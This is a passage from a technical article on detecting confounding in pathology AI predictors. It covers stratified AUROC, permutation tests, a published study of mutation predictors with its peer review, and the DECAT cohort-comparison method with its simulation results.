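This is exact when the within-stratum value is a pair-weighted average. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) proves a more detailed version, with a separate AUROC for each combination of the positive's and the negative's stratum. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) had already given the formula for two groups.

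When there are many strata, w is small. With 20 equally large cancer types and the same mutation rate in each, only 5% of pairs lie within a type, so a pooled AUROC of 0.90 is arithmetically compatible with any within-type AUROC from 0 to 1.

The within-stratum AUROC can be higher than the pooled one. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes every slide look a little more like a mutated tumour. A predictor might rank the slides within each hospital well but misrank many pairs from different hospitals. A higher AUROC within strata can therefore also be a sign that the score depends on the hospital.

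### A true alarm and a false one

Recall the probe that knows only the cancer type, with two equally common types and mutation rates of 80% and 20%. With 1,000 tumours of each type, there are 1,000 mutated and 1,000 unmutated tumours, which make a million pairs. Of these, 800 × 200 + 200 × 800 = 320,000 lie inside one type, so w = 0.32. The probe ties on all of them, for a within-stratum AUROC of 0.50. It gets 640,000 of the other 680,000 pairs right, for a between-stratum AUROC of 0.94. The pooled value is

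0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80.

The drop from 0.80 to 0.50 is a true alarm.

Suppose a disease has four levels of severity, with 100 patients at each, and an outcome becomes more common as severity rises. A probe reads severity exactly from an image and uses nothing else. The researcher has recorded only whether each patient's disease is mild or severe.

| Severity | Patients with the outcome | Patients without it | Recorded stratum |
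|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | Mild |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | Mild |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | Severe |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | Severe |

The probe ranks 31,000 of the 40,000 pairs correctly and ties on 6,000, so its pooled AUROC is 0.85. Within each stratum, it ranks 2,700 of 6,400 pairs correctly and ties on 3,000, so the AUROC is about 0.66. The AUROC falls because patients in the same stratum resemble each other, and similar patients are harder to rank. The drop looks like confounding, but there is none, because the probe reads exactly what a doctor would want it to read.

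In this example w is again 0.32 and the between-stratum AUROC is again 0.94. Suppose the cancer probe also picked up a weak but real sign of the mutation, enough for an AUROC of 0.66 within each cancer type, while cancer type still dominated its scores. All its AUROCs would then match the severity probe's, so we can't distinguish a partly confounded probe from a sound one by the AUROCs alone.

The same table can also describe confounding that stratification misses. Suppose the four levels are four hospitals with different mutation rates, the probe recognises only the hospital, and the researcher records only which of two regions each hospital is in. Stratifying by region still lowers the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.66. The remaining 0.66 comes entirely from the hospital, though it looks like real signal. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) warns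 that cutting a continuous confounder such as age into coarse bands can also leave confounding undetected, and advises trying several ways of cutting it. Finer strata would reveal the confounding in the hospital example, because the probe's AUROC within each hospital is 0.50, but they would make the false alarm in the severity example worse, because the severity probe's AUROC within each level of severity is also 0.50.

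Clinical statisticians attribute such drops to *case mix*, the variety of patients in a group. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a heart-disease model evaluated in several studies. The model's C statistic, a measure closely related to AUROC, rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. A significance test doesn't remove the problem. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* examined a permutation test for changes in the C statistic between two populations. The test detected a difference when only the case mix had changed, and missed weaker predictor effects when a more varied case mix compensated for them.

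The within-stratum AUROC of a trusted predictor would be a better benchmark than the pooled AUROC. In the severity example, a doctor who graded severity perfectly would also score 0.66 within strata, so the probe's drop would not be a concern. Mutations often have no such benchmark, because a pathologist can't see the mutation and a genetic test would score close to 1 in every stratum.

### Stratified results on tumour slides

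Dawood and colleagues applied stratification to predictors of mutations and other molecular markers, using slides from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* describes much of the design and includes the reviewers' objections and the replies.

Dawood and colleagues trained their predictors on TCGA and used CPTAC, another public collection of tumour data, as an external test. They first used CLAM, a network that learns how much weight to give each patch of a slide, and SlideGraph∞, a network that treats a slide as a graph. During the review they added TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. Using TITAN's representations, they trained a separate logistic regression for each marker and a small neural network that predicted all the markers together.

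To choose the strata, they measured how strongly the markers were associated in each cohort, using odds ratios and Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two yes-or-no attributes coincide more or less often than expected by chance. They also limited the expected share of false discoveries. Any marker or clinical feature significantly associated with the target became a candidate for stratification, including tumour grade and the total number of mutations in the tumour. They then computed AUROCs within strata and ran permutation tests, using AUROC only to detect confounding, not to measure clinical value.

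For TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer, the predictors built on TITAN had these AUROCs, according to Nature Biomedical Engineering:

| Predictor | TCGA, all tumours | TCGA, high-grade only | CPTAC, all tumours | CPTAC, high-grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Network for all markers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The drops of 0.06 and 0.09 within TCGA are hard to interpret, because grade resembles severity in the false-alarm case. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) describes the study's "ideal" model as one that predicts a marker only from its biological effects in tissue. A higher grade may be one of those effects, so even an ideal model could lose accuracy when comparing tumours of the same grade.

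The lower values on CPTAC are stronger evidence of a problem, because the link between grade and mutation differs there. But CPTAC slides may also differ from TCGA slides in staining and scanning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grade.

A TP53 predictor trained on TCGA had an AUROC of 0.70 among high-grade endometrial tumours in TCGA but 0.36 among those in CPTAC, which is worse than guessing. Dawood and colleagues think this is because TP53 mutations are more common in high-grade tumours in TCGA and less common in CPTAC. That explanation seems incomplete, because an AUROC computed only among high-grade tumours doesn't depend on how many of them are mutated. The predictor must have relied on something that still varies within that group. Chance could also explain the 0.36 if the group is small. With 30 mutated and 30 unmutated tumours, a useless predictor would score at least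 that far from 0.5 about 6% of the time.

The BRAF results are easier to interpret. AUROC for BRAF mutations dropped substantially when Dawood and colleagues stratified by microsatellite instability, and AUROC for instability dropped when they stratified by BRAF. The distinction matters for treatment because instability predicts a response to immune checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack the tumour, whereas drugs that block BRAF and related proteins target the common V600E mutation. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the paper's warning that a model which can't separate the two would misguide treatment. This is a problem whether or not one causes the other.

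### What the reviewers asked

After a reviewer asked whether the drops were specific to the chosen models, Dawood and colleagues added the TITAN experiments and found the same pattern. A flaw in one architecture is therefore unlikely to explain the drops, but case mix still could, because it would affect every architecture.

Another reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations explained the results better than biology did. In reply, Dawood and colleagues compared breast cancer patients with and without a given marker. The two groups barely differed in age and sex, differed at most moderately in race, and differed more in grade. Dawood and colleagues also repeated the analysis in 717 White patients. The AUROC for oestrogen-receptor status was 0.85 among all of them and 0.66 among those with grade 1 tumours. These checks make demographics an unlikely cause of the results,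 though the second does not address case mix within a grade.

In the same reply, they trained separate models within each grade, and the AUROC for TP53 mutations in breast cancer fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. Some of that fall may reflect smaller training sets. The reviewer had asked whether the number of training examples per subgroup limited performance. Dawood and colleagues answered that every type of model showed the pattern, and that no realistic dataset could cover all combinations of markers. This answer doesn't separate the effect of a smaller training set from that of removing grade, though it makes a reasonable point about what larger datasets can achieve.

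The remaining reviewer found the statistical procedure hard to follow and questioned the use of AUROC. In response, Dawood and colleagues added a diagram of the permutation tests and said that AUROC does not show whether a model is ready for use. None of the three reviewers asked how far AUROC would fall within a grade merely because tumours of the same grade look alike.

### Shuffling labels within strata

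A permutation null can estimate how well a model would do if only the confounder linked images to labels. Chaibub Neto shuffles the labels within each level of the confounder. If the confounder is cancer type, for example, each type would keep its mutation rate, but labels would be unrelated to appearance among tumours of the same type. He then retrains the model on the shuffled data, records its AUROC and repeats this many times.

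He tried the procedure on three simulated datasets. With both strong confounding and a real disease signal, the null was centred near 0.9, while the model trained on the true labels scored about 0.98, so the procedure can detect real signal even when confounding is strong. With confounding and no disease signal, the model scored about 0.75, well inside the null (p = 0.59). Without confounding, the null was centred around 0.5.

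Chaibub Neto also proposed using the centre of the null to measure how much the confounder contributes. A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that this measure is biased whenever there is real signal too. They consider a linear model in which disease Y affects a feature X with strength θ_XY, a confounder A affects X with strength θ_XA, and θ_AY describes the link between A and Y. If all variables have variance 1, the confounder contributes θ_XA · θ_AY to the covariance of X and Y. Shuffling within levels of A gives an average covariance of

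θ_XA · θ_AY + θ_XY · θ_AY².

Suppose θ_XY = 0.5, θ_XA = 0.3 and θ_AY = 0.6. The confounder's contribution is 0.18, but the shuffled data give 0.36. The extra 0.18 arises because the real signal also varies with the confounder. If a disease is more common in older people, so are its symptoms, and shuffling labels within age groups does not remove that difference between the groups.

The severity example has the same problem. Shuffling outcomes separately among mild and severe patients, with the probe frozen, gives an average AUROC of 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80. Most of the probe's advantage over guessing would then appear to come from confounding, although none of it does.

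Chaibub Neto and colleagues draw a causal diagram, use it to work out which variables should be independent of each other, and check whether they are. For instance, if an adjustment has removed a confounder's influence on the features, the model's score should not depend on the confounder among people with the same disease status. They tested this on mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease in which age was a confounder. Matching patients and healthy people by age produced the expected pattern, but subtracting the estimated effect of age from each feature did not, and the classifier still learned from age.

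This approach depends on the diagram being right. In the severity example, patients with severe disease get higher scores than patients with mild disease even when both have the outcome. Someone who had drawn the mild–severe split as a confounder would wrongly conclude that the probe was confounded.

### Small strata and many candidates

Splitting the data makes each AUROC less precise. For a predictor that only guesses, the standard error with m positives and n negatives is

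√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

If a predictor is uninformative within a stratum, the standard error of its AUROC there is about 0.04 with 100 positives and 100 negatives. With 10 of each it is 0.13, so values from 0.24 to 0.76 would be consistent with chance. Sudjianto and Liu illustrate their decomposition with six examples that have a pooled AUROC of 0.89 and an AUROC of 0.50 in one of two clusters, but the 0.50 is calculated from only two positive-negative pairs.

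Small strata can also produce misleadingly high values. *Prediction of Moderate-to-Severe Sepsis-Associated Acute Kidney Injury* reports an anomalously high AUROC among patients with liver disease, who made up only 1–2% of the patients. It attributes the high AUROC to the small size of this group and advises particular caution when using the model for these patients.

Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, compute a separate AUROC for each patient instead of splitting the data. The AUROC for patient i uses all positive–negative pairs and weights each pair by the similarity of its two members to patient i. A person's similarity to patient i is (1 − d)¹⁵, where d is the average difference between them over all recorded characteristics and ranges from 0 to 1. If everyone had the same similarity, the result would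 be the ordinary AUROC.

Ren and colleagues say that the method identifies weak regions without loss of power. It uses every patient, but the weights fall quickly with distance. The similarity is only about 0.035 at a distance of 0.2, so most of the information still comes from close neighbours. They tested the method on PREVENT, an American model of cardiovascular risk. In held-out health-survey data, the ordinary AUROC was 0.88 in the region where the method predicted good performance and 0.78 in the other. In UK Biobank, the two AUROCs differed by only 0.05. They caution that a low value may result from the make-up of the cohort rather than from the model, so case mix remains a problem.

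Testing many candidate variables produces false alarms by chance. If none of 20 candidates matters, independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant drop. Reporting only the largest drop also exaggerates its size. Dawood and colleagues limited false discoveries when they tested for associations between markers, but that step doesn't limit false alarms in later comparisons of AUROCs. That step also favours variables closely tied to the outcome, including measures of severity, which can cause a drop without confounding. In their replies to the reviewers, they recommend choosing the strata in advance, calculating statistical power for each stratum, reporting confidence intervals and comparing models with simple baselines such as grade.

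### Mediators, common effects and variables nobody tried

Stratifying on a mediator can make a sound predictor appear to fail, and more data doesn't fix this. For example, a probe that detects TP53 mutations only through the irregular nuclei they cause is sound, but its AUROC is 0.50 among tumours with equally irregular nuclei, because stratifying on irregularity removes the signal the probe uses.

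Stratifying on a common effect of two variables can instead create an association between them. Suppose mutation and bad staining are independent in 400 tumours, with 100 tumours in each of the four combinations. A laboratory re-examines every tumour that is mutated or badly stained. The re-examined group contains 200 mutated tumours, half of them badly stained, and 100 unmutated tumours, all of them badly stained. A probe that scores slides only on staining, with well-stained slides higher, has an AUROC of 0.50 over all the tumours but 0.75 among those re-examined. AUROC can't be computed in the other stratum, which contains no mutated tumours, so the probe appears to work much better within strata than overall.

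A dataset may already be a single stratum of a common effect. Chaibub Neto gives the example of volunteers for a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. Younger people are more likely to enrol because they tend to be more comfortable with the technology, and people with the disease are more likely to enrol because they have a reason to. Age and disease thus both affect enrolment, and because the data contain only people who enrolled, this adds to any link between the two.

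If AUROC barely drops within strata, that is evidence only about the variables used to form the strata. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, trained models to predict patients' sex, age group and self-reported race from 1.3 million slides at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, covering 25 organs and 69 combinations of organ and attribute. To find out whether the models relied on diagnosis, they grouped specimens with similar diagnosis texts and computed AUROC within each group.

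Diagnosis could have been a useful shortcut for predicting age group in breast tissue. In one group of breast specimens, mostly benign tumours called fibroadenomas, 30.3% of cases came from patients aged 20 to 34, compared with 10.2% of breast cases overall. Yet the AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.874. Across all organs, the average drops were 0.022 for age group, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex. In a control with random labels, the average difference was within 0.001 of zero, which suggests that the calculation didn't create the drops.

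These results are good evidence that broad diagnosis explains little of the models' performance. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their groups don't fully capture differences within a disease, clinical history or the way doctors take samples. For race and skin, the pooled AUROC was 0.793. The model may be detecting pigment in the skin, or it may be recognising the body site, if specimens come from different parts of the body in different groups of patients. Comparing specimens with the same diagnosis might not reveal that a model relies on body site.

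## Testing for spurious signal by comparing cohorts: how DECAT works

Steiner and colleagues at AstraZeneca developed DECAT (Diagnostic Evaluation of Cross-modal Alignment and Transfer), which, unlike stratification, needs no record of the suspected variable. It compares groups of patients that differ in some way, even if nobody knows how. DECAT trains a probe on one group and uses it to score patients in two others. If the predictive signal carries over between groups but the scores shift, DECAT classifies the signal as spurious.

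### Inputs and verdicts

DECAT is meant for *multimodal* models, which combine several independent kinds of measurement, or *modalities*, from the same patient. Here the modalities are a tumour slide and RNA sequencing, which measures how active the tumour's genes are. A model learns from paired slides and RNA samples in a training cohort, A, without outcome labels. The analyst then freezes the model and computes representations for a reference cohort, A′, which resembles A, and for two other cohorts, B and C.

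DECAT also needs outcome labels, such as TP53 status. It trains probes on the labels in A′ and B, and uses those in C only when it resamples patients to estimate uncertainty. For each outcome and modality, it returns one of five verdicts:

- *Shared*: the signal is stable across cohorts and lies in what the two modalities have in common.
- *Spurious*: the signal carries over to other cohorts, but the scores shift between them.
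- *Modality-specific*: the signal is stable but confined to one modality.
- *No signal*: the representation does not predict the outcome better than chance.
- *Indeterminate*: the evidence fits none of these.

*Factorized* models split each representation into a part shared by both modalities and a part specific to one, while *entangled* models mix shared and modality-specific signal in a single vector.

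### Agreement and localisation

To measure agreement between modalities, DECAT compares the shared part of patient i's slide representation, h_i, with the shared part of the RNA representation, r_i. For entangled models it uses the whole vectors. The statistic is

A_norm = average of cos(h_i, r_i) − average of cos(h_i, r_j) for i ≠ j,

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A positive value means that a patient's slide resembles that patient's own RNA sample more than it resembles other people's.

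Agreement can also come from a confounder, for example when one hospital handles both the slide and the RNA sample. Van Assel, Regev and colleagues analyse this problem in a linear model in *When to Align, When to Predict* (2026). Suppose a common factor contributes variance v to a direction in each modality, and independent noise adds variance n. The correlation between the modalities along that direction is v/(v + n), whether the common factor is biology or a technical artefact. A model that aligns the modalities keeps the directions with the highest correlations, so it recovers all the biology only if every biological correlation exceeds every technical one.

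Van Assel and colleagues found such a mixture in RNA and surface-protein measurements from 90,000 bone-marrow cells, where donor, site and batch effects contaminate both. Removing the strongest batch direction did not solve the problem, because the next one took its place. Steiner and colleagues likewise found in their simulations that a strong batch effect alone could make A_norm significant.

DECAT computes a second agreement statistic, B_norm, which measures whether a patient's slide and RNA sample lie equally close to typical points in the shared space. DECAT reports B_norm but does not use it to reach a verdict.

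For factorized models, DECAT then locates the predictive signal. It trains one probe on the shared part of the representation and another on the specific part, using five-fold cross-validation in A′, and computes

Δ_shared = AUROC(shared part) − AUROC(specific part).

A clearly positive difference indicates that the signal is in the shared part, and a clearly negative one indicates that it is in the specific part. Neither result rules out confounding, because a hospital's signature can end up in either part.

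### Transfer and stability

To test whether the signal carries over, DECAT trains one probe, f_A′, on cohort A′ and another, f_B, on cohort B. It applies both to the patients in C and computes

P_transfer = Spearman correlation of f_A′(z_i) and f_B(z_i) over the patients i in C,

where z_i is the part of the representation that carries the signal. The Spearman correlation compares rankings and equals 1 if both probes put the patients in the same order. It does not measure whether the ranking is right. Two probes that had both learned to recognise the hospital would agree very well.

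The stability statistic, D, supplies the evidence of confounding. DECAT computes it in four steps:

1. Take the coefficients W of the probe trained on A′, divide each by the standard deviation σ of its coordinate in A′, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the probe direction w = (W/σ) / ‖W/σ‖.
2. Score every patient in A′, B and C by projecting the representation onto that direction: s_i = z_i · w.
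3. Replace each score in B and C by its quantile in A′, which is the share of A′ patients whose scores are no higher.
4. Compute the Wasserstein-1 distance between the quantiles in B and those in C.

When the cohorts are the same size, this distance is the average absolute difference between their quantiles, paired in sorted order. If three patients in B have quantiles 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and three in C have 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the distance is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.13.

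Suppose the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every cohort, and a staining difference raises them by 1 standard deviation in B and by 1.2 in C. The average quantile is then 0.76 in B and 0.80 in C, so D is about 0.04. Quantiles put both cohorts on a common scale, but they compress large shifts. If staining raised the scores by 5 standard deviations in B and 6 in C, nearly everyone in both cohorts would outscore all of A′, and D would fall to about 0.0002. Steiner and colleagues observed this saturation in their simulations and consider shifts of that size unrealistic.

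D compares B with C, not with A′, so if B and C both came from the same new hospital, that hospital's stain could raise all their scores equally and leave D near zero. D does not measure the ordering of patients, although Steiner and colleagues describe a high D as instability in that ordering. Each patient has one score along one fixed direction, so the order of any two patients never changes. Only the position of a cohort's scores relative to the reference cohort changes.

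### Shuffled data as the yardstick

DECAT has no fixed cut-offs such as "D above 0.05". It compares each statistic with a permutation null, and the shuffling differs from one statistic to the next:

| Statistic | What DECAT shuffles | What the null represents |
|---|---|---|
| A_norm | Which RNA sample belongs to which slide | No patient-specific agreement |
| Signal presence and Δ_shared | Outcome labels in A′ | No relation between representation and outcome |
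| P_transfer | Outcome labels in A′ and in B | Probes that learned nothing real |
| D | Which patients belong to B and which to C | No difference between the cohorts |

To test for signal, DECAT takes the best AUROC among probes on the shared part, the specific part and both together. It then shuffles the labels 200 times and retrains the probes each time. The p-value is (1 + k) / 201, where k is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. Retraining matters because a probe with many inputs and few patients can score well above 0.5 by chance, especially if it is the best of three.

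For transfer, DECAT also resamples the patients in C to obtain a confidence interval, whose lower end must exceed the 97.5th percentile of the null. For D, the statistic itself must reach the 97.5th percentile. The probe comes from A′, so DECAT keeps it fixed during the shuffling.

In the staining example, with 1,000 patients in each cohort, shuffled cohorts would give a D above roughly 0.02 only 2.5% of the time. With 100 patients in each, that cut-off would be about 0.07. The true difference of 0.04 would therefore usually be significant in the larger cohorts but not in the smaller ones. With enough patients, even a trivial difference between two hospitals becomes significant.

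DECAT doesn't standardize the cohorts separately before computing D. Researchers often subtract each cohort's mean and divide by its standard deviation to remove differences between sites. In the staining example, this would move both sets of scores back to the same place and make D almost zero. Steiner and colleagues report that separate standardization reduces detection to near zero.

### The order of decisions

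DECAT applies its rules in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fits:

1. **Spurious**, if P_transfer is significant and D reaches its cut-off.
2. **Shared**, if A_norm is significant, the signal test gives p < 0.05, P_transfer is significant and D is below its cut-off. For factorized models, Δ_shared must also place the signal in the shared part.
3. **Modality-specific**, if the signal test gives p < 0.05, P_transfer is significant, D is below its cut-off, and Δ_shared places the signal in the specific part.
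4. **No signal**, if the signal test gives p ≥ 0.05.
5. **Indeterminate** otherwise.

DECAT applies the rule for spurious signal first because confounding can look like either shared or modality-specific signal. The rule can apply even if the signal test fails, since a shift between cohorts can be real even when the AUROC in A′ is marginal. If D is high but the two probes disagree about the patients in C, the verdict is usually indeterminate, because DECAT cannot distinguish an unstable signal from a weak probe.

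DECAT skips the localisation step for entangled models. It classifies their stable signals as shared whenever A_norm is significant, which it normally is for a model trained to make the modalities agree.

With slides alone, DECAT drops A_norm and Δ_shared. The possible verdicts are then "spurious", "transferable", "no signal" and "indeterminate", where "transferable" covers every stable signal.

### A real change in the outcome also shifts the scores

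A high D does not by itself distinguish confounding from a genuine difference between cohorts. Suppose a probe detects TP53 mutations by their true effects on tissue. Mutated tumours have the same distribution of scores in every cohort, as do unmutated ones, and mutated tumours score higher throughout the range. If the cohorts differ only in how many tumours carry the mutation, then

D = |mutation rate in C − mutation rate in B| × (AUROC − 0.5).

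This holds because the average A′ quantile of a mutated tumour exceeds that of an unmutated one by exactly AUROC − 0.5. With an AUROC of 0.80 and mutation rates of 30% in B and 50% in C, D is (0.5 − 0.3) × (0.80 − 0.5) = 0.06. With 1,000 patients in each cohort, the cut-off would be about 0.03, so D would exceed it. The two probes would also agree on the patients in C, so DECAT would classify a sound probe's signal as spurious.

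*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes *prevalence shift*, a change in how common the outcome is, from *acquisition shift*, a change in how the images are acquired, and *population shift*, a change in the patients. D can react to all three. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) points out that a change in image characteristics can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence.

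Their method separates the two by estimating the prevalence in the new data, resampling the reference data to match it, and testing for a difference again. If the difference disappears, they attribute it to prevalence. With 1,000 test images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts in X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. DECAT already has outcome labels for B and C, so it could resample the two cohorts to the same mutation rate and recompute D without estimating prevalence. Its decision rules do not include this step.

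Roschewitz and colleagues also measured how much a test misses when it uses only a model's outputs, as D does. Such a test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women in chest X-ray data. In mammograms from 250 examinations, it detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while nearly all the tests that compared whole representations detected at least 80%. This insensitivity is partly desirable in DECAT, because a scanner change that doesn't affect a probe's scores doesn't harm that probe. But a low D is evidence only about the difference between B and C, not about whether the probe uses the scanner.

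### The simulated patients

To find out how often the verdicts are right, Steiner and colleagues built a simulator in which they control the source of the signal. Each patient has four hidden factors: shared biology z_s, slide-specific biology z_h, RNA-specific biology z_r, and a batch factor b, which stands for hospital effects and other nuisances common to both modalities. Each factor consists of 50 independent, normally distributed numbers. The measurements are

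slide = β_s A_s z_s + β_h A_h z_h + β_b A_b b + noise,
RNA = β_s B_s z_s + β_r B_r z_r + β_b B_b b + noise.

The A's and B's are random matrices that spread each factor over 1,024 measurements, and the β's set each factor's strength. In the baseline setting, the three kinds of biology have strength 1 and the batch factor has strength 0.75. The signal has three times the variance of the noise.

A second equation assigns the outcome. It adds up one weighted combination of numbers from each factor:

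score = α_s (w_s · z_s) + α_h (w_h · z_h) + α_r (w_r · z_r) + α_b (w_b · b) + noise.

The outcome is positive if the score exceeds zero. The signal is purely shared when only α_s is nonzero and directly confounded when only α_b is nonzero. With an α of 0.25, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.1, the chosen factor explains about 20%, 50%, 72% or 83% of the variation in the score, respectively.

The cohorts differ only in the batch factor. Its average is zero in A and A′, shifts by 2 standard deviations in B, and shifts 20% further in the same direction in C. For tests of direct confounding, the simulator shifts the average exactly along w_b, the combination that determines the outcome.

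This design makes the test easier in one respect, because shifting the batch factor changes the outcome's prevalence when that factor drives the outcome. At α_b = 0.5, positive outcomes rise from 50% in A′ to about 92% in B and 96% in C. When shared biology drives the outcome, prevalence stays at 50% in all three cohorts. The simulations therefore never combine a shared signal with a genuine change in prevalence, which is the situation in which D would raise a false alarm.

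The batch factor also relates to the outcome in the same way in every cohort, so a probe that had learned this factor could still rank new patients correctly. The signal is spurious only because the simulator defines the batch factor as non-biological. Steiner and colleagues note another simplification, which is that biology and batch are independent in the simulator but may not be in real data. They therefore regard the detection rates for confounding as an optimistic upper bound.

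They tested four kinds of model:

- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is linear and entangled. It finds combinations of slide and RNA measurements that correlate as strongly as possible.
- CLIP is a nonlinear, entangled model. It trains two neural networks to give matching slides and RNA samples similar vectors, and mismatched ones different vectors.
- A simplified form of JIVE (Joint and Individual Variation Explained) is linear and factorized. It uses the CCA directions as the shared part and summarises what remains in each modality as the specific part.
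- DisentangledSSL is nonlinear and factorized. It trains networks for the shared part first, then for the specific parts, with a penalty for overlap. Steiner and colleagues used four penalty strengths.

This makes seven models per simulated dataset, or 2,555 trained representations across the 365 datasets. Because the models never use outcome labels, each representation could be reused for many outcomes and cohort sizes, which gave 589,050 verdicts in all.

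### How often the verdicts were right

With 1,000 patients in each evaluation cohort and at least moderate signal (α of 0.5 or more), DECAT returned the correct verdict at these rates:

| True source of the signal | CCA | CLIP | JIVE | DisentangledSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared biology | 95–98% | 95–98% | 88–96% | 37–86% |
| Batch factor (direct confounding) | 23–45% | 58–83% | 23–45% | 58–83% |
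| Slide-specific biology | 0% | 0% | 92–96% | 22–94% |
| None | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |

Detection of direct confounding ranged from poor to fairly good, depending on the model, and was considerably worse when the signal was weak (α of 0.25). The simulator may explain part of the difficulty. At α_b = 1.1, only about 34 out of 1,000 patients in B have a negative outcome, which leaves few negative examples to train the second probe on.

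Steiner and colleagues also report a "conservative" accuracy, which counts an indeterminate verdict as correct. It reaches 99–100% for direct confounding in factorized models at strong signal. DECAT therefore rarely gave a wrong verdict in these cases, but a procedure that always returned "indeterminate" would score 100%. The rates in the table are more useful to anyone who wants a warning about confounding.

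For shared signals, D was falsely significant in about 5% of cases, somewhat more than the 2.5% expected from the cut-off alone.

The detection rates also depend heavily on how visible the batch factor is. Steiner and colleagues set its strength to 0.75 because direct confounding became trivial to detect at 1.0. DECAT detected nearly all direct confounding when they raised the strength to 1.5, but almost none when they instead doubled the strength of shared biology, because the batch factor was then too faint in the representations.

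With the strong batch factor, however, DECAT almost never recognised shared biology in factorized models. The formula from Van Assel and colleagues suggests why. With the simulator's baseline settings, the correlation between modalities is roughly 0.96 along a direction of shared biology and 0.93 along a batch direction. With the stronger batch factor, these values become 0.94 and 0.97. Each factor has 50 directions, but the shared part of the representation has room for only 50 in total, so the batch factor takes most of the space.

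### More data, more false "shared" verdicts

For entangled models, larger cohorts made DECAT more likely to classify a signal as shared when it was not. With CCA, the rate of this error rose from almost zero with 50 patients per cohort to 22% with 1,000. It also rose with the strength of the signal, from 1% at α = 0.25 to 24% at α = 1.1.

For an entangled model, DECAT calls a signal shared only if the modalities agree, the signal is predictive and transfers, and D is low. All of these conditions can hold even when the outcome depends only on slide-specific biology, if some of that biology remains in the slide's vector. The two modalities still agree because their vectors also contain plenty of shared biology unrelated to the outcome, and D stays low because slide-specific biology doesn't differ between cohorts. The tests for signal and transfer often fail with few patients, which prevents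 a false verdict, but with many patients both succeed and DECAT wrongly calls the signal shared.

A confounded signal can be labeled as shared in the same way whenever D fails to detect it. At 1,000 patients, DECAT labeled 25% of directly confounded signals as shared when used with CCA and 20% when used with CLIP.

With factorized models, DECAT made almost no false claims of shared signal, because Δ_shared must first show that the signal is in the shared part. Otherwise, the verdict is indeterminate. This requirement also reduces sensitivity, as the lower detection of shared biology in the table shows. Factorized and entangled models differ most on outcomes that depend about equally on shared, slide-specific and RNA-specific biology, where no definite verdict is right. With 1,000 patients, DECAT returned "indeterminate" in 90–95% of these cases for factorized models, but gave a definite verdict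 in over 90% for entangled models.

### Switching off one measurement at a time

Steiner and colleagues also disabled each measurement in turn and reran the decision rules. Without D, DECAT could no longer classify any signal as spurious, and false shared verdicts for entangled models rose from 16% to 29%. Without Δ_shared, correct shared verdicts for factorized models rose from 60% to 95%, but false shared verdicts rose from 0% to 25% and DECAT could no longer detect modality-specific signal.

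Some of the other results follow from the rules. For example, a shared verdict requires A_norm, so disabling A_norm necessarily eliminates shared verdicts. Likewise, Steiner and colleagues disabled P_transfer by treating every transfer test as failed, which rules out all verdicts except "no signal" and "indeterminate". Treating every transfer test as passed would have been more informative, because it would show how many false alarms D produces alone.

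### Where detection breaks down

DECAT can detect a confounder only if the difference between B and C affects it, a version of the general need for environments that differ. Steiner and colleagues tested this by turning the direction in which the batch factor shifts away from the direction that determines the outcome:

| Direction of the shift | Models | Called spurious | Called shared | Indeterminate |
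|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the confounder | Entangled | 46% | 22% | 19% |
| Along the confounder | Factorized | 44% | 0% | 46% |
| Partly along it | Entangled | 30% | 44% | 13% |
| Partly along it | Factorized | 28% | 0% | 62% |
| Random | Entangled | 4% | 72% | 10% |
| Random | Factorized | 5% | 0% | 86% |

These figures pool all signal strengths, all of which are directly confounded. A random direction in 50 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the confounder's direction, so a shift of 2 standard deviations typically moves only about 0.28 standard deviations along the confounder in B and 0.34 in C. Even for a probe that had learned only the confounder, this would give a D below 0.02, less than the cut-off of about 0.03.

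Steiner and colleagues argue that a confounder unaffected by the shift does not threaten predictions in that cohort. That is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to use a model on patients like those in C, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model recognises mutations, or who plans to use it elsewhere. The error is also serious for an entangled model, where DECAT classified most of the confounded signals as shared.

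Proxies were harder to detect even when the shift pointed in the right direction. To simulate them, Steiner and colleagues mixed some of the batch factor into the modality-specific biology:

z_h′ = z_h + γ · proxy,

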